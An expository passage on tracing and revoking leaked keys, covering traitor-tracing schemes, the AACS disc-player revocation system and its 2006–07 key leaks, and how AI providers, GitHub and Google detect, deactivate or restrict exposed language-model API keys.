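Chor, Fiat and Naor also designed more efficient schemes, which divide subscribers among many smaller tracing schemes. Even these were impractical against large groups of colluders. Naor and Pinkas calculated in *Threshold Traitor Tracing* that the best of them would need 21,270,000 ciphertexts per session key for a million subscribers and 1,000 colluders.

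Naor and Pinkas reduced this number by ignoring decoders that work badly. The earlier schemes could trace any decoder that had more than a negligible chance of decrypting the programme, but few people would pay for a decoder that often fails. If an operator encrypts each minute of a programme separately, a decoder that works 90% of the time loses one minute in ten.

In the proposal's simplest scheme, the operator encrypts each session key under only one randomly chosen row of keys. A decoder with keys from half the rows loses half the programme. To work more than three-quarters of the time, it needs keys from more than three-quarters of the rows, and these are enough to identify a leaker. The operator also keeps the assignment of keys secret, so colluders don't know which of their keys would incriminate a particular person.

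This scheme needs only 4,000 ciphertexts for a million subscribers and 1,000 colluders, but each subscriber has to store about 53,000 keys. Another version reduces storage to 10,000 keys per subscriber but needs 64,500 ciphertexts. Storage mattered because the keys had to fit on a smart card.

### Tracing a sealed decoder

To count matches, the operator must know which keys the decoder contains, and extracting them from a chip may be difficult. In black-box tracing, the operator instead feeds the decoder specially prepared broadcasts and observes whether it can decrypt them.

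In the scheme with rows of keys, the operator can test one row at a time. It replaces the ciphertext for the first key in the row with random data, then the ciphertexts for the first two keys, and so on. If the decoder starts failing when the operator replaces the seventh ciphertext, it was using the seventh key. Repeating this for every row gives the operator a list of the decoder's keys, which it can compare with its subscribers' keys.

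Chen warns that a decoder with two keys from the same row can detect the test by decrypting the share with both keys, and can refuse to play if the results differ. This refusal still helps the operator, because it starts when one of the decoder's own keys stops working. A decoder that remembered the test and refused to play anything afterwards would be a harder problem.

Boneh, Sahai and Waters (2006) test subscribers directly in *Fully Collusion Resistant Traitor Tracing with Short Ciphertexts and Private Keys*. They put subscribers in a fixed order and prepare a series of test broadcasts, each of which can be decrypted by one fewer subscriber than the last. With eight subscribers, all eight can decrypt test 1, subscribers 2 to 8 can decrypt test 2, and so on until only subscriber 8 can decrypt test 8 and nobody can decrypt test 9.

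Suppose a pirate decoder contains the keys of subscribers 3 and 6 and picks one at random each time. It always succeeds on tests 1 to 3, because both keys work. On tests 4 to 6 only subscriber 6's key works, so it succeeds half the time. From test 7 on it always fails. Its success rate drops after test 3 and again after test 6, which identifies both leakers.

A pirate might program the decoder to behave less predictably, but it cannot avoid a drop. If pᵢ is the decoder's success rate on test i, then

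(p₁ − p₂) + (p₂ − p₃) + … + (p₈ − p₉) = p₁ − p₉

Test 1 is equivalent to an ordinary broadcast. If the decoder always works on ordinary broadcasts, p₁ is 1, while p₉ is practically zero because nobody can decrypt test 9. The eight drops from one test to the next therefore add up to about 1, so at least one must be about 1/8 or more. For N subscribers and a decoder that succeeds on a fraction ε of ordinary broadcasts, at least one drop must be about ε/N or more.

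Boneh and colleagues design the encryption so that nobody can distinguish two consecutive tests without the key of the one subscriber whom the later test excludes. A decoder whose success rate changes between tests 3 and 4 must therefore contain subscriber 3's key. The same is true of a decoder that detects a test and refuses to play, since it can detect the change from test 3 to test 4 only by using that key.

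### How many trials the operator needs

The operator runs each test a limited number of times, so it can only estimate the success rates, and an innocent subscriber might appear to cause a drop by chance.

Suppose the operator measures every success rate to within ε/(4N) of its true value and accuses anyone whose measured drop is at least ε/(2N). A true drop of ε/N will always be large enough to count. If the true rate does not change at all, the measured drop will be too small, except in the borderline case where both estimates are wrong by the maximum amount in opposite directions. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, shows that the operator can achieve this accuracy by running each test

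8(N/ε)² ln(2(N + 1)/δ)

times, where δ is the acceptable chance of an error anywhere in the process. Boneh and colleagues print a smaller number, which grows only as N ln N. That looks too low, because measuring a difference of size d generally takes on the order of 1/d² trials.

With eight subscribers, a decoder that always works and a 1% chance of error, the formula gives about 3,840 trials for each test, or 34,500 for all nine. With 1,048,576 subscribers, each test would need about 170 trillion trials, which is impractical.

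The calculation assumes the worst case, in which the decoder contains a very large number of leaked keys and each accounts for a tiny drop. A decoder with only one leaked key is much easier to trace. It works on every test up to that subscriber's and fails on all later ones, so the operator can start in the middle and halve the range each time. Finding one subscriber among 1,048,576 takes 20 tests. If the decoder works only nine times in ten on tests it should pass, an operator who runs each test five times would go wrong in at most about one search in 5,000.

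The operator also needs an efficient way to create the test broadcasts. The simplest method is to give each subscriber a separate key and replace some ciphertexts with random data, but this again requires a ciphertext for every subscriber. Boneh and colleagues instead arrange the subscribers in a square grid and create encrypted components for each row and column. A receiver combines the components for its own row and column to recover the session key. A grid for 1,048,576 subscribers has 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns, so the broadcast grows with the square root of the number of subscribers. Each subscriber's key stays the same size as subscribers are added, and the scheme works however many of them collude.

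Zhandry (2024), in *Optimal Traitor Tracing from Pairings*, used the same branch of mathematics to build a scheme in which the sizes of keys and ciphertexts do not depend on the number of users. Earlier schemes of this kind grew at least as fast as the cube root of that number. However, smaller ciphertexts do not reduce the number of trials needed to measure a small drop.

### Could the operator have framed the subscriber?

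In all the schemes described so far, the operator creates the subscribers' keys or knows the secret used to derive them. So if a decoder contains subscriber 011's keys, either the subscriber or the operator might have leaked them.

In 1996, the cryptographer Birgit Pfitzmann raised the problem that a dishonest operator could build a decoder with an innocent subscriber's keys, pretend to have found it, and accuse the subscriber of piracy. Naor and Pinkas reply that providers of many other services could fabricate evidence in similar ways, and that there is little sign that they do.

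This reasonably answers the suspicion that operators will frame their customers, but an operator's master keys could also leak by accident. The operator whose keys turned up on a second-hand computer would have had trouble proving that a pirate decoder's keys came from a subscriber, because anyone who had the disk could have produced the same keys.

Pfitzmann's solution is asymmetric traitor tracing. The operator and subscriber create the subscriber's key together, using a protocol that doesn't reveal the complete key to the operator. The operator can still recognise the key if it appears in a pirate decoder. The operator then gets information that it could not have produced by itself and can show to a court.

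Pfitzmann's construction relies on secure multi-party computation, a general method for calculating a result from several people's secrets without revealing them. Naor and Pinkas considered it too inefficient because the parties have to carry out the calculation as a circuit of elementary operations.

Later researchers have reduced the need to trust the operator in other ways:

- Branco, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Traitor Tracing Without Trusted Authority from Registered Functional Encryption*, removed the central authority altogether. In their test with 1,024 users, encryption took about 50 milliseconds and decryption about 4.
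- Goyal, Snyder and Yadugiri (2026), in *Decentralizing Traitor Tracing*, split the setup among several authorities. They were also concerned about privacy, since a single authority with the master keys can read every message.

Asymmetric tracing proves that the key did not come from the operator, but it cannot prove that the subscriber leaked it deliberately. A thief who copied the key from the subscriber's receiver would leave the same evidence.

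### What has to be true for tracing to work

Tracing identifies a set of keys, so the operator needs a reliable record of who received them. Naor and Pinkas suggest registering subscribers and checking their identities in person, which also makes it harder for one pirate to collect many sets of keys. A pirate who opens ten subscriptions under false names counts as ten colluders, and a scheme designed for up to five colluders might then accuse an innocent person. Boneh and colleagues' scheme would still trace the keys correctly, but only to the false names.

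The guarantee also covers identifying only one leaker, because a group may build a decoder entirely from one member's keys, and testing that decoder cannot reveal the others. Naor and Pinkas propose combining tracing with broadcast encryption. The operator excludes the leaker it has found, tests the decoder again, and repeats until the decoder stops working. The disc-encryption system AACS later used broadcast encryption to exclude individual players.

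Repeated testing requires a decoder that behaves the same way each time. Naor and Pinkas assume that the operator can reset the decoder to its original state and that it will not destroy itself when it detects a test. Boneh and colleagues assume that it does not remember earlier inputs, although they cite a method by Kiayias and Yung for tracing decoders that do. A pirate service on the internet is harder to test than a captured decoder, because its owner can block a customer who seems suspicious or change the keys during testing.

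Finally, the scheme works only if pirates distribute decryption keys rather than the programme itself. In the 1990s this seemed a safe assumption for television, because a pirate station would have been expensive to run and easy to find. Naor and Pinkas made the same argument about online databases, where a pirate would have to copy the whole database and keep the copy up to date.

Card sharing avoids tracing without needing a pirate station, because the server sends out control words and never a subscriber's personal keys. Fiat and Tassa, in *Dynamic Traitor Tracing*, noted that ordinary tracing schemes fail if a pirate publishes the short-lived control words on the internet or rebroadcasts the programme. Watermarks still work in these cases, but according to the encyclopedia entry *Tracing traitors*, they cost more than traitor tracing and offer weaker security guarantees.

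An AI relay also keeps its API keys secret, but it has to send one to the provider for every answer it resells. If an investigator sends a distinctive request through the relay, the provider can search its logs for that request and find the key without any traitor-tracing scheme.

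## AACS: revoking one disc player's keys

The Advanced Access Content System (AACS) protects films on Blu-ray and HD DVD, the high-definition successors to the DVD. All DVD players of one model shared a key, so revoking a leaked key would have stopped every player of that model. AACS made it possible to give each player its own keys and revoke them separately. Film, electronics and computer companies, including Disney, Sony, Toshiba and Intel, set up a licensing body, AACS LA, to issue the keys and decide which to revoke. AACS LA first publicly revoked keys in the spring of 2007, after attackers had extracted keys from players and posted them online.

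### How a disc excludes a player

Each player contains a set of secret device keys. Each disc contains a media key block, which is a table of many encrypted copies of one key, the media key. According to the specification by AACS LA (2019), a player opens a disc in three steps:

1. It finds the entry in the block that applies to it and uses its device keys to compute a processing key for that entry.
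2. It decrypts the entry with the processing key, which gives it the media key.
3. It uses the media key to unlock the title keys, which decrypt the film.

To revoke a player, AACS LA issues a new block with no entry that the player's device keys can open, and factories put this block on new discs. The block on a disc can't change after pressing, so a revoked player can still play old discs, and a pirate with the leaked keys can still copy them.

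Computers are an exception because a computer's disc drive checks the identity of the playback software before working with it. Each media key block includes a list of revoked software, and the drive stores the newest list it has read. Inserting one new disc can therefore stop old software from playing anything in that drive, including discs that played the day before.

A pay-television card can store a new key when the operator sends one, but a disc player may never receive anything except discs. Naor and colleagues call such a device a stateless receiver. The player must compute the media key from the current disc and its factory-installed keys, so every new disc must exclude all the players that AACS LA has ever revoked.

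### Covering everyone except the revoked

Naor and colleagues' solution is to choose overlapping groups of receivers in advance and give each group a key that only its members can obtain. To send a message, the authority picks groups that together include every receiver except the revoked ones, and encrypts the media key once for each chosen group. Revoked receivers gain nothing by pooling their keys, because none of them belongs to any of the chosen groups.

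The groups come from a tree. Suppose there are eight receivers, numbered 1 to 8. The root of the tree stands for all eight and splits into 1–4 and 5–8. Each half splits into pairs, and each pair into single receivers.

In the complete-subtree method, each node in the tree represents a group of receivers and has its own random key. Receiver 3 has four keys, for the groups 1–8, 1–4, 3–4 and 3 alone. To revoke receiver 3, the authority must avoid those four keys. It can reach everyone else with the keys for 5–8, 1–2 and 4, so it needs three encryptions. With N receivers, revoking one takes log₂ N encryptions, one for each level below the root. Revoking r receivers takes at most r log₂(N/r) encryptions, which is fewer than r log₂ N because their paths overlap near the root.

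The subset-difference method also allows groups that contain every receiver in a subtree except those in a smaller subtree inside it. The authority can then revoke receiver 3 with a single encryption, to the group "1–8 except 3".

For r revoked receivers, this method needs at most 2r − 1 encryptions. The authority takes two revoked receivers whose paths meet at a point with no other revoked receiver below it. At most two groups cover everyone else below that point. The authority then treats the whole subtree below the point as one revoked receiver and repeats the process. Each round leaves one fewer revoked receiver, so after r − 1 rounds only one remains. It needs at most one more group, for a total of at most 2(r − 1) + 1. For example, revoking receivers 1 and 3 takes three groups: "1–2 except 1", "3–4 except 3" and "1–8 except 1–4".

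The shorter message requires each receiver to have access to many more keys. With eight receivers, each belongs to 17 of these groups. AACS numbers its devices with 31 bits, and a single tree of that size would put each device in about 8.6 billion groups, far too many to store a key for each.

In Naor and colleagues' scheme, the receiver computes the keys when it needs them. For each subtree, the authority gives the top point a random label. It puts the label through a one-way function with three outputs: a label for the left branch, a label for the right branch, and an encryption key. It then does the same with each new label, down to the bottom of the subtree. Anyone with the label of one point can compute all the labels and keys below it, but not those above it.

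In the full tree, the key computed at a point encrypts messages for every receiver except those below that point. Receiver 3 must therefore be unable to compute the key at its own position. The authority gives receiver 3 the labels of 5–8, 1–2 and 4, the points just off its path from the root. From these it can compute the key that excludes any other receiver, but not the key that excludes itself. It also needs two labels for the subtree 1–4, one label for the subtree 3–4, and one key for messages to every receiver, for a total of six labels and one key.

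| | Complete subtree | Subset difference |
|---|---|---|
| Encryptions to revoke r of N receivers, at most | r log₂(N/r) | 2r − 1 |
| Keys or labels each receiver stores | log₂ N + 1 | ½(log₂ N)² + ½ log₂ N + 1 |
| Encryptions for N = 8, r = 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Keys or labels for N = 8 | 4 | 7 |
| Encryptions for N = 2³¹, r = 1,000, at most | about 21,000 | 1,999 |
| Keys or labels for N = 2³¹ | 32 | 497 |

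AACS uses the subset-difference method. Its device keys are that method's labels, and its processing keys are the encryption keys computed from those labels. According to a reader's comment on *AACS* (2007), a post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, AACS divides its tree into 512 separate subtrees, which reduces the number of device keys per player to 253.

Revocation takes up little space on the disc. AACS LA's specification gives an average of 1.28 encryptions per revoked device, at 21 bytes per encryption, so one megabyte has room for about 39,000 separate revocations.

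### Tracing and revoking in turn

A media key block can exclude only devices that AACS LA knows are compromised. If AACS LA has a pirate decoder but does not know whose keys are inside, it can use the same groups to find out.

Suppose the decoder contains receiver 6's keys, and the current message encrypts the media key once, for the group of receivers 1–8. The authority splits this group into 1–4 and 5–8 and encrypts the media key separately for each. If the decoder still works, the authority runs a black-box test and finds that the decoder depends on the encryption for 5–8. It splits that group into 5–6 and 7–8, and then splits 5–6 into 5 and 6. After three splits it has found receiver 6 and can revoke it.

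The authority can also stop early, in which case it may never learn whose keys the decoder contained. If the decoder fails after a split, the authority can use the new groups on future discs, and the decoder will not play them. No honest receiver loses access, because the new groups still include everyone. Naor and colleagues accept this weaker result because their practical aim is to disable the decoder. Their method also merges groups that have shown no sign of a leak, so disabling a decoder built from t receivers' keys takes at most 5t − 1 groups.

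Kiayias and Pehlivanoglu, in *Pirate Evolution*, show how a pirate can exploit the early stop. In the complete-subtree version of the example, a pirate with receiver 6's keys first sells a decoder that contains only the key for 1–8. The authority splits that group, which disables the decoder but doesn't show which receiver leaked. The pirate then sells a decoder with the key for 5–8, then one with the key for 5–6, and finally one with the key for receiver 6 alone. The authority has to find and disable four decoders, all made from one leaked set of keys.

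In a single subset-difference tree the size of AACS's, one leaked set of device keys could supply up to 31 successive decoders, and ten sets could supply more than 300. If the authority starts with the tree divided into 256 parts, each set could supply up to 23. Even if AACS LA could disable a decoder every four weeks, a pirate with 23 decoders could keep operating for almost two years.

Encrypting the media key separately for every receiver would prevent this attack, but the block would need billions of entries. *Defending against the pirate evolution attack* (Jin, Lotspiech and Pehlivanoglu, 2010) describes a more efficient defence for the subset-difference method, which AACS has adopted.

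*Traitors Collaborating in Public* (Billet and Phan, 2009) describes another attack, in which many owners each publish only keys that they share with many other receivers. In the complete-subtree example, receiver 2 might publish the key for 1–4 and receiver 7 the key for 5–8. Each owner is then one of four suspects. To block a decoder that has both keys, the authority must avoid both groups, which means using smaller groups and a longer message. If enough owners publish keys, the authority runs out of space for the message on the disc.

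For a block with room for ρ entries, Billet and Phan calculate that about ρ ln ρ randomly chosen owners are enough, or ρ if each can see which keys are still missing. Each owner shares the published keys with at least N/(2ρ) receivers. One megabyte holds 2²⁰/21 entries, or about 50,000, so the attack would take about 540,000 owners acting independently or 50,000 working together, each with at least 21,000 others to hide among. Billet and Phan say "some thousand" would do, but they appear to have miscalculated 2²⁰/21 as about 3,100.

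Even 50,000 is a lot of people to extract keys from their own players, and each player would need different keys. Owners of the same software player would count as one if every copy contained the same keys. The attack therefore seems much less of a threat than a few skilled attackers with several players.

A pirate could also keep the device keys private and sell access to them. Freedom to Tinker describes a website where people upload a disc's header and receive that disc's title keys. AACS's designers anticipated this and included a way to trace the device keys behind such a site.

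AACS was also designed to trace copies of the film itself. A disc can contain several versions of a short scene, each encrypted under a different key and marked with a different watermark, so the watermarks in a pirated copy show which keys decrypted it. In *Tracing and Revoking Pirate Rebroadcasts*, Kiayias and Pehlivanoglu call AACS the only scheme then known that could both trace keys from a copied film and revoke them.

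### The leaks of 2006 and 2007

The attackers who broke AACS needed none of these techniques. On 26 December 2006, someone using the name muslix64 published BackupHDDVD, a program that could decrypt an HD DVD if the user supplied the right keys. Attackers got the keys from software players on ordinary computers. A player must have its keys in memory while it decrypts a film, and anyone who controls the computer can read that memory with a debugger, a standard programming tool.

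Title keys for individual films appeared online in January 2007, according to TechRadar's *Spanner in works for Blu-ray, HD DVD hackers*. A processing key followed in February. The first key that AACS LA could attribute to a particular player appeared late that month, according to Princeton CITP's *AACS Updated, Broken Again* (2007). The leaked keys differed in how much content they could decrypt and in how well they could be traced to their source.

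| Leaked key | What it opens | What it identifies | How to make it useless on new discs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title key | One film | The film, but no player | Use a different title key |
| Processing key | Every disc with the same entry in its media key block | A group of players | Use different groups in the block |
| A player's full set of device keys | Every disc until revocation | One position in the tree | Exclude that position |

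According to a reader's comment on Princeton CITP's post, AACS leaves one position unassigned in each of the 512 subtrees. Until AACS LA revokes a device in a subtree, the media key block has a single entry covering every position in that subtree except the unassigned one. All the players in the subtree compute the same processing key for that entry. A subtree has 2²² positions, so the leaked processing key could have come from a player at any of about 4.2 million positions.

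AACS LA could retire that processing key without revoking any player by splitting the group on future discs. But the attacker would still have a working player and could read the next processing key from its memory. Only revoking the player's device keys would stop this.

Princeton CITP's *Software HD-DVD/Blu-ray Players Updated* (2007) points out that revoking the leaked keys would have limited the damage, but would also have stopped law-abiding users of the affected software from playing new discs. AACS LA could not revoke the keys immediately in any case, because the licence agreement required it to give manufacturers 90 days' notice so that they could update their products. Pirates could keep using the leaked keys during that time.

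On 6 April 2007 Corel released an update that gave its software player WinDVD new keys. A notice to customers, reproduced in *WinDVD new keys* (jmac698, 2007), warned that without the update AACS playback would stop working, both for new discs and for those they already owned. Old discs were probably affected because the drive stores a list of revoked software. AACS LA announced that it had expired the keys of the software under attack, and that owners could get new ones through a "straightforward online update". The publisher of PowerDVD, another software player, also issued a patch.

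Attackers could install the update too. CDRinfo reported that instructions for defeating the new version of WinDVD had already appeared on Doom9, a forum about video copying. Another method used the updated program with the HD DVD drive sold for Microsoft's Xbox 360 console.

The first discs to exclude the leaked keys were due to go on sale on 22 May, about three months after the leak. Some customers got copies early and confirmed that the old keys no longer worked. But on 17 May, five days before the official release date, the Antiguan company SlySoft updated AnyDVD, the copying software it sold, to work on the new discs. SlySoft had apparently extracted a key from a different player and kept it secret until AACS LA had revoked the others.

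Princeton CITP expected AACS LA to identify SlySoft's key by examining the program, and then to revoke it. But revocation would take another 90 days, and an attacker with several keys could release them one at a time. Shortening the notice period would help only to a point, because preparing and shipping new discs takes at least several weeks. Freedom to Tinker later reported that popular copying tools could decrypt all four generations of discs, even though each had new keys.

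### When thousands of people have the same keys

After revocation, the leaked keys could not open new discs, as the system's designers intended. The attackers recovered quickly because they could extract keys from another player faster than AACS LA could revoke the previous ones. Revocation also affected honest owners because AACS lets a manufacturer share one set of keys among many devices instead of giving each device its own.

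AACS LA's spokesman Michael Ayers told PC World that each hardware player had its own set of keys, which the organisation could revoke without affecting any other player. Every copy of a given version of a software player, however, contained the same keys, so revoking WinDVD's keys disabled the old version for every user. EFF quotes Jon Healey of the Los Angeles Times, who called the process "a blunt instrument" because it affected everyone using WinDVD and PowerDVD, whether or not they had copied films.

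Naor and colleagues designed the tree so that an authority can revoke all the players from one manufacturer by excluding a single branch, which counts as one revocation. Cutting off a million people this way therefore doesn't require a longer media key block than cutting off one. Disabling an API key that a whole company shares is just as easy.

The leaked keys identified the software but not the copy they came from. If every copy had contained different keys, AACS LA could have revoked only the attackers' copy. Corel could not tell the attackers from its other users, so it had to offer new keys to all of them.

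WinDVD users regained access more cheaply than pay-television subscribers who needed new smart cards, because they could download the update for free. Owners of hardware players might also need updates. One reader of Princeton CITP's post had found a slip in a Blu-ray box set of the BBC's *Planet Earth* that suggested checking the player manufacturer's website for new firmware "to ensure the best possible viewing experience", but did not mention revoked keys.

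Unique keys would not have solved the whole problem. Other readers pointed out that players of the same model usually have the same weaknesses, so an attacker who has extracted the keys from one can buy another and repeat the attack. AACS LA could revoke each unit after its keys appeared, which would not prevent the next extraction, or revoke the whole model, which would cut off every honest owner who had not received an update.

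## Keys posted in public code: automatic scanning and deactivation

After attackers posted AACS keys online, AACS LA had to work out which players the keys came from and then wait for factories to press new discs. An AI provider that finds one of its API keys in public code can look up the account and switch the key off straight away. It doesn't have to decide whether the key's traffic looks suspicious, because anyone can read the key and so using it is no longer good evidence that the user is authorized.

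### How GitHub finds keys

GitHub, the largest website for storing and sharing code, automatically searches for leaked keys. Under its *Secret scanning partner program*, a provider registers a pattern that matches the format of its keys and a web address where it can receive reports. GitHub recommends that each key contain a prefix unique to the provider (older Google keys start with "AIza" and Anthropic's with "sk-ant"), a random string and a 32-bit checksum, a short value calculated from the rest of the key. The checksum helps to rule out strings that only look like keys, since a made-up string has only one chance in about 4.3 billion (2³²) of containing the right value.

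GitHub scans for API keys in public repositories, where developers keep a project's files, and in public packages on npm, a library of JavaScript code. It searches comments, titles and wiki pages as well as code. When it finds a likely key, it sends the key to the provider, usually with the address of the page. It signs the report so the provider can verify that GitHub sent it. GitHub scans private repositories only if the owner has turned scanning on, and it then alerts the repository's administrators and the person who added the key, rather than the provider.

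GitHub recommends that providers treat every key it reports as compromised, but lets them decide whether to revoke the key, issue a new one or contact the owner.

Anthropic joined the programme in August 2024 (GitHub, 2024). According to Anthropic's *API Key Best Practices*, the company automatically deactivates any Claude key that GitHub finds in a public repository and emails the affected user.

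OpenAI joined in June 2021. GitHub (2021) announced that OpenAI would automatically disable exposed keys and notify their owners, a process that would take "just a few seconds". OpenAI's *Best practices for API key safety* does not mention automatic disabling. It advises customers who believe a key has leaked to replace it immediately.

Google blocks leaked keys from using Gemini, its family of AI models. In *API key is leaked*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a developer whose key had stopped working wrote that they had never shared it or put it on GitHub. Google may have made a mistake, or the key may have leaked somewhere the developer had not considered. Either way, the developer needed a new key.

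GitHub's programme does not cover the rest of the web. *Agents in the Wild* (2026), a study of the AI-agent forum Moltbook, found 572 strings that looked like API keys in posts and comments by 101 agents. At least one was in Anthropic's format, though a matching string may not be a working key. The security researcher Silas Cutler started a project that searches the web for exposed keys and reports them to the companies that issued them. The project would work better if more companies made reporting easy, according to Consumer Reports' *KeyDrop Scans The Web for Publicly Exposed API Keys*. Someone who finds a stray Claude key can't switch it off through Anthropic's administration system, because that requires an administrator's key from the same organization, according to GitGuardian's *Claude API Key*.

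### How many keys leak, and how long they last

Developers were leaking keys long before language-model APIs existed. *How Bad Can It Git?* (Meli, McNiece and Reaves, 2019) was the first large study of secrets on GitHub. It found them in more than 100,000 repositories, with thousands of new leaks each day (SC Magazine, 2019).

Many developers did nothing when they learned of a leak. According to Sophos News (2019), those who tried to fix it usually removed the key in a new commit (a saved set of changes). Earlier commits stay in the project's history, so anyone could still find the key there.

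The most recent counts come from GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked secrets and so benefits if the problem looks large. *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub commits in 2025, 34% more than in 2024. Of these, 1,275,105 were for AI services, up 81%. They included 113,000 keys for the Chinese AI company DeepSeek.

GitGuardian counts search tools and software for building agents as AI services, so many of these keys would not give access to a frontier model. It separately reports 7.12 Claude keys per million commits. If that rate held across the 1.94 billion public commits of 2025, they would contain about 14,000 Claude keys, including any duplicates.

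Not all of the keys worked. GitGuardian counts every match for keys with a distinctive prefix or structure, but for formats that often produce false matches, it counts a secret only if the first copy it finds is valid. In configuration files for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to other software, for example, GitGuardian found 24,008 unique secrets and confirmed that 2,117 (8.8%) worked.

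Keys that do work may keep working for years. GitGuardian retested secrets it had confirmed as valid in 2022 and found that nearly 70% still worked in January 2025 and just over 64% in January 2026. These figures cover secrets of every kind. They are probably a poor guide to Claude keys on GitHub, which Anthropic now deactivates automatically, and a better guide to services that rely on owners to deactivate their keys.

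GitGuardian attributes the delay to the difficulty of replacing a key. Developers copy the same key into build systems and several repositories, and share it with other teams and suppliers. If nobody knows everywhere the key is used, leaving it active is the only choice certain not to break anything.

### Keys inside iPhone apps

A key can also leak without appearing in public code. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mind your key*, tested 444 free iPhone apps with language-model features. They ran each app on a phone, routed its traffic through a computer that could decrypt it, and typed in a test prompt. They then replayed the app's request with a different short message to see whether a stranger could get an answer.

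They found exposed access in 282 apps (64%) and confirmed that 146 of these were fully exploitable. The sample left out apps that required payment before anyone could use the AI features, so the rate may differ for those apps.

The 282 apps leaked access in three ways:

- According to Cyber Security News (2026), 54 apps sent the AI provider's own API key, in readable form.
- Another 92 sent prompts to a server run by the developer, which answered anyone who contacted it.
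- The remaining 136 or so also used the developer's server but sent it a token, a temporary pass that a stranger could copy and reuse.

Revoking API keys would help only with the 54 apps that leaked their keys. It would also disable each app's AI features for every honest user until the developer supplied a new key. If the key is built into the app, each user would have to install an update, as WinDVD's customers did.

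The other apps keep the provider's key on the developer's server, so a stranger can use the model through it without having the key. The provider receives valid requests from the developer's server and cannot tell which began with a stranger. Only the developer can fix this, by making the server check who is sending each request.

Gao and colleagues warned the developers and tested the 282 apps again three months later. Only 28% had fixed the problem. The paper gives conflicting figures for how many apps were still exploitable, with 72% in the abstract, which would be about 203 apps, and 66 apps in the introduction. Of those 66, 36 had servers open to anyone and 30 had faulty token checks. Some tokens were valid for up to 100 years, and some servers accepted tokens that had already expired.

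### Maps keys that opened Gemini

Some of Google's keys were public because Google had told its customers to publish them. A website that displays a Google map has an API key in the code of its page, where any visitor can read it. Google used these keys to work out which project to bill and told developers that they were not secrets. Leon, in *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules*, a February 2026 article for the security company Truffle Security, explains how they became secrets:

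1. A developer creates a key for Google Maps and puts it in a public web page. By default, the key works for every service that the customer has enabled in the same project.
2. Months or years later, a colleague enables Gemini in that project, perhaps for an internal prototype.
3. The Maps key now works for Gemini as well, and Google does not warn anyone.

A stranger could then copy the key from the web page and use Gemini at the owner's expense. The key also gave access to files the owner had uploaded to Gemini.

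Truffle Security searched the November 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and found 2,863 live keys with this problem. Their owners included major financial institutions, security companies and Google. One of Google's keys had been on a public product page since at least February 2023, before the Gemini API existed.

Android apps contain similar keys. ThaiCERT's *Hardcoded Google API Keys in Android Apps Expose Gemini AI Access* (2026) cites a scan by the security company Quokka that found more than 35,000 Google API keys in about 250,000 apps. A key gives access to Gemini only if its project has Gemini enabled.

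Stolen Google keys have led to very large bills. Truffle Security's *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue* (2026) cites two self-reported cases, one from a Reddit user who was charged about $82,000 within 48 hours of the theft of a Gemini key and one from another developer who was billed $1 million.

Deleting an exposed Maps key would stop the thief but also break the map on the honest website. A narrower remedy is to remove the key's access to Gemini and let it keep working for Maps. Google tells customers to do this by listing the services the key may use, leaving Gemini off the list, and creating a separate key for any program that needs Gemini. A pay-television operator can similarly change the conditions stored on one card without cancelling it.

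If the website used the key only for Maps, its visitors will notice nothing. But if the colleague's prototype was using the same key for Gemini, the prototype will stop working until it has its own key.

Truffle Security reported the keys to Google on 21 November 2025, and four days later Google replied that they were working as intended. After Truffle Security produced examples from Google's own websites, Google reclassified the report as a bug on 2 December and asked for the full list of exposed keys. By 12 December it had begun blocking those keys from Gemini.

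This did not help owners whose exposed keys nobody had reported, so Google also changed the rules for everyone. On 7 May 2026, Gemini began blocking unrestricted keys that had gone unused for a long time. On 19 June, as Google had announced, Gemini stopped accepting any unrestricted key. New keys from Google AI Studio, Google's site for Gemini developers, are "auth keys", which act as a service account and by default work only for Gemini. Google scheduled Gemini to reject all the older standard keys in September 2026.

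The new rules interrupted service for some honest customers. Before the June deadline, Google temporarily refused some requests made with unrestricted keys as a preview of the change. In the forum thread *Email about "Secure your Gemini API access by Jun 19, 2026" seems wrong*, one developer reported that the errors continued even after the team restricted all its keys.

### Deleted keys that still work

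A key may keep working after its owner deletes it. In *Google API keys keep working after you delete them*, a May 2026 article for the security company Aikido, Leon measured this delay for Google's older keys. In each of ten trials, Leon created a key, deleted it, and sent three to five requests a second with it until none had succeeded for several minutes. The delay ranged from nearly 8 minutes to nearly 23, with a median of about 16.

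The delay occurs because many servers check Google's keys, and the deletion reaches them gradually. Some servers reject the key within seconds, while others continue to accept it. Engineers call such a system "eventually consistent" because all the servers will end up with the same information, though it may differ between them for a while. This design makes a worldwide service faster, since each server can check its own cached copy of a key's status instead of querying a central database every time.

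Over the whole delay, about 49% of requests from the United States and Europe succeeded, compared with 22% from Southeast Asia. Leon suggests caching as one possible reason for the difference, but could only observe Google's system from outside, so the exact role of cached copies is uncertain.

A thief can exploit the delay even when most servers have stopped accepting the deleted key. One minute after deletion, 79% of requests succeeded in one trial and 5% in another. At 5%, a thief sending five requests a second will succeed about once in 20 attempts, or once every four seconds.

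Other credentials stop working much sooner:

| Credential | Time it keeps working after deletion | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Older Google API key | About 8 to 23 minutes | Leon's ten trials |
| Newer Gemini key | About 1 minute | Leon's test |
| Google service account key | About 5 seconds | Leon's test |
| Amazon Web Services access key | About 4 seconds | Earlier research that Leon cites |

Google closed Leon's report as "won't fix". As Leon understands it, Google regards the delay as a known property of the system, not a security flaw. But two of Google's credential types stop working far sooner, so the size of its network cannot fully explain the delay.

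Another 23 minutes of theft would cost about $650 at the rate the Reddit user reported. The delay may do more harm if the thief wants the owner's files, because copying them could take only a few requests. Even four seconds can be too long, because a thief on Amazon's service could use that time to create new credentials with the deleted key.

Leon advises owners to assume that a deleted Google key will work for another 30 minutes and to watch its usage during that time. Once Google's servers start rejecting the key, the owner's usage graph groups the failed requests with those from any other deleted key under the label "apikey:UNKNOWN". The owner cannot easily tell whether a thief is still trying the key or one of the owner's own programs is using an old one.

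### Deactivating at once or warning the owner first

Anthropic's approach stops the thief as soon as possible, but it also stops any product that uses the key, possibly before anyone has read the email. Some other companies in GitHub's programme let the owner decide when to revoke the key. Cloudsmith, which hosts software packages, notifies the user and the workspace's owners so that they can revoke it. Proof advises customers to create a replacement before revoking a leaked key, so that programs relying on it keep working. Google gives the same advice to owners who suspect a leak.

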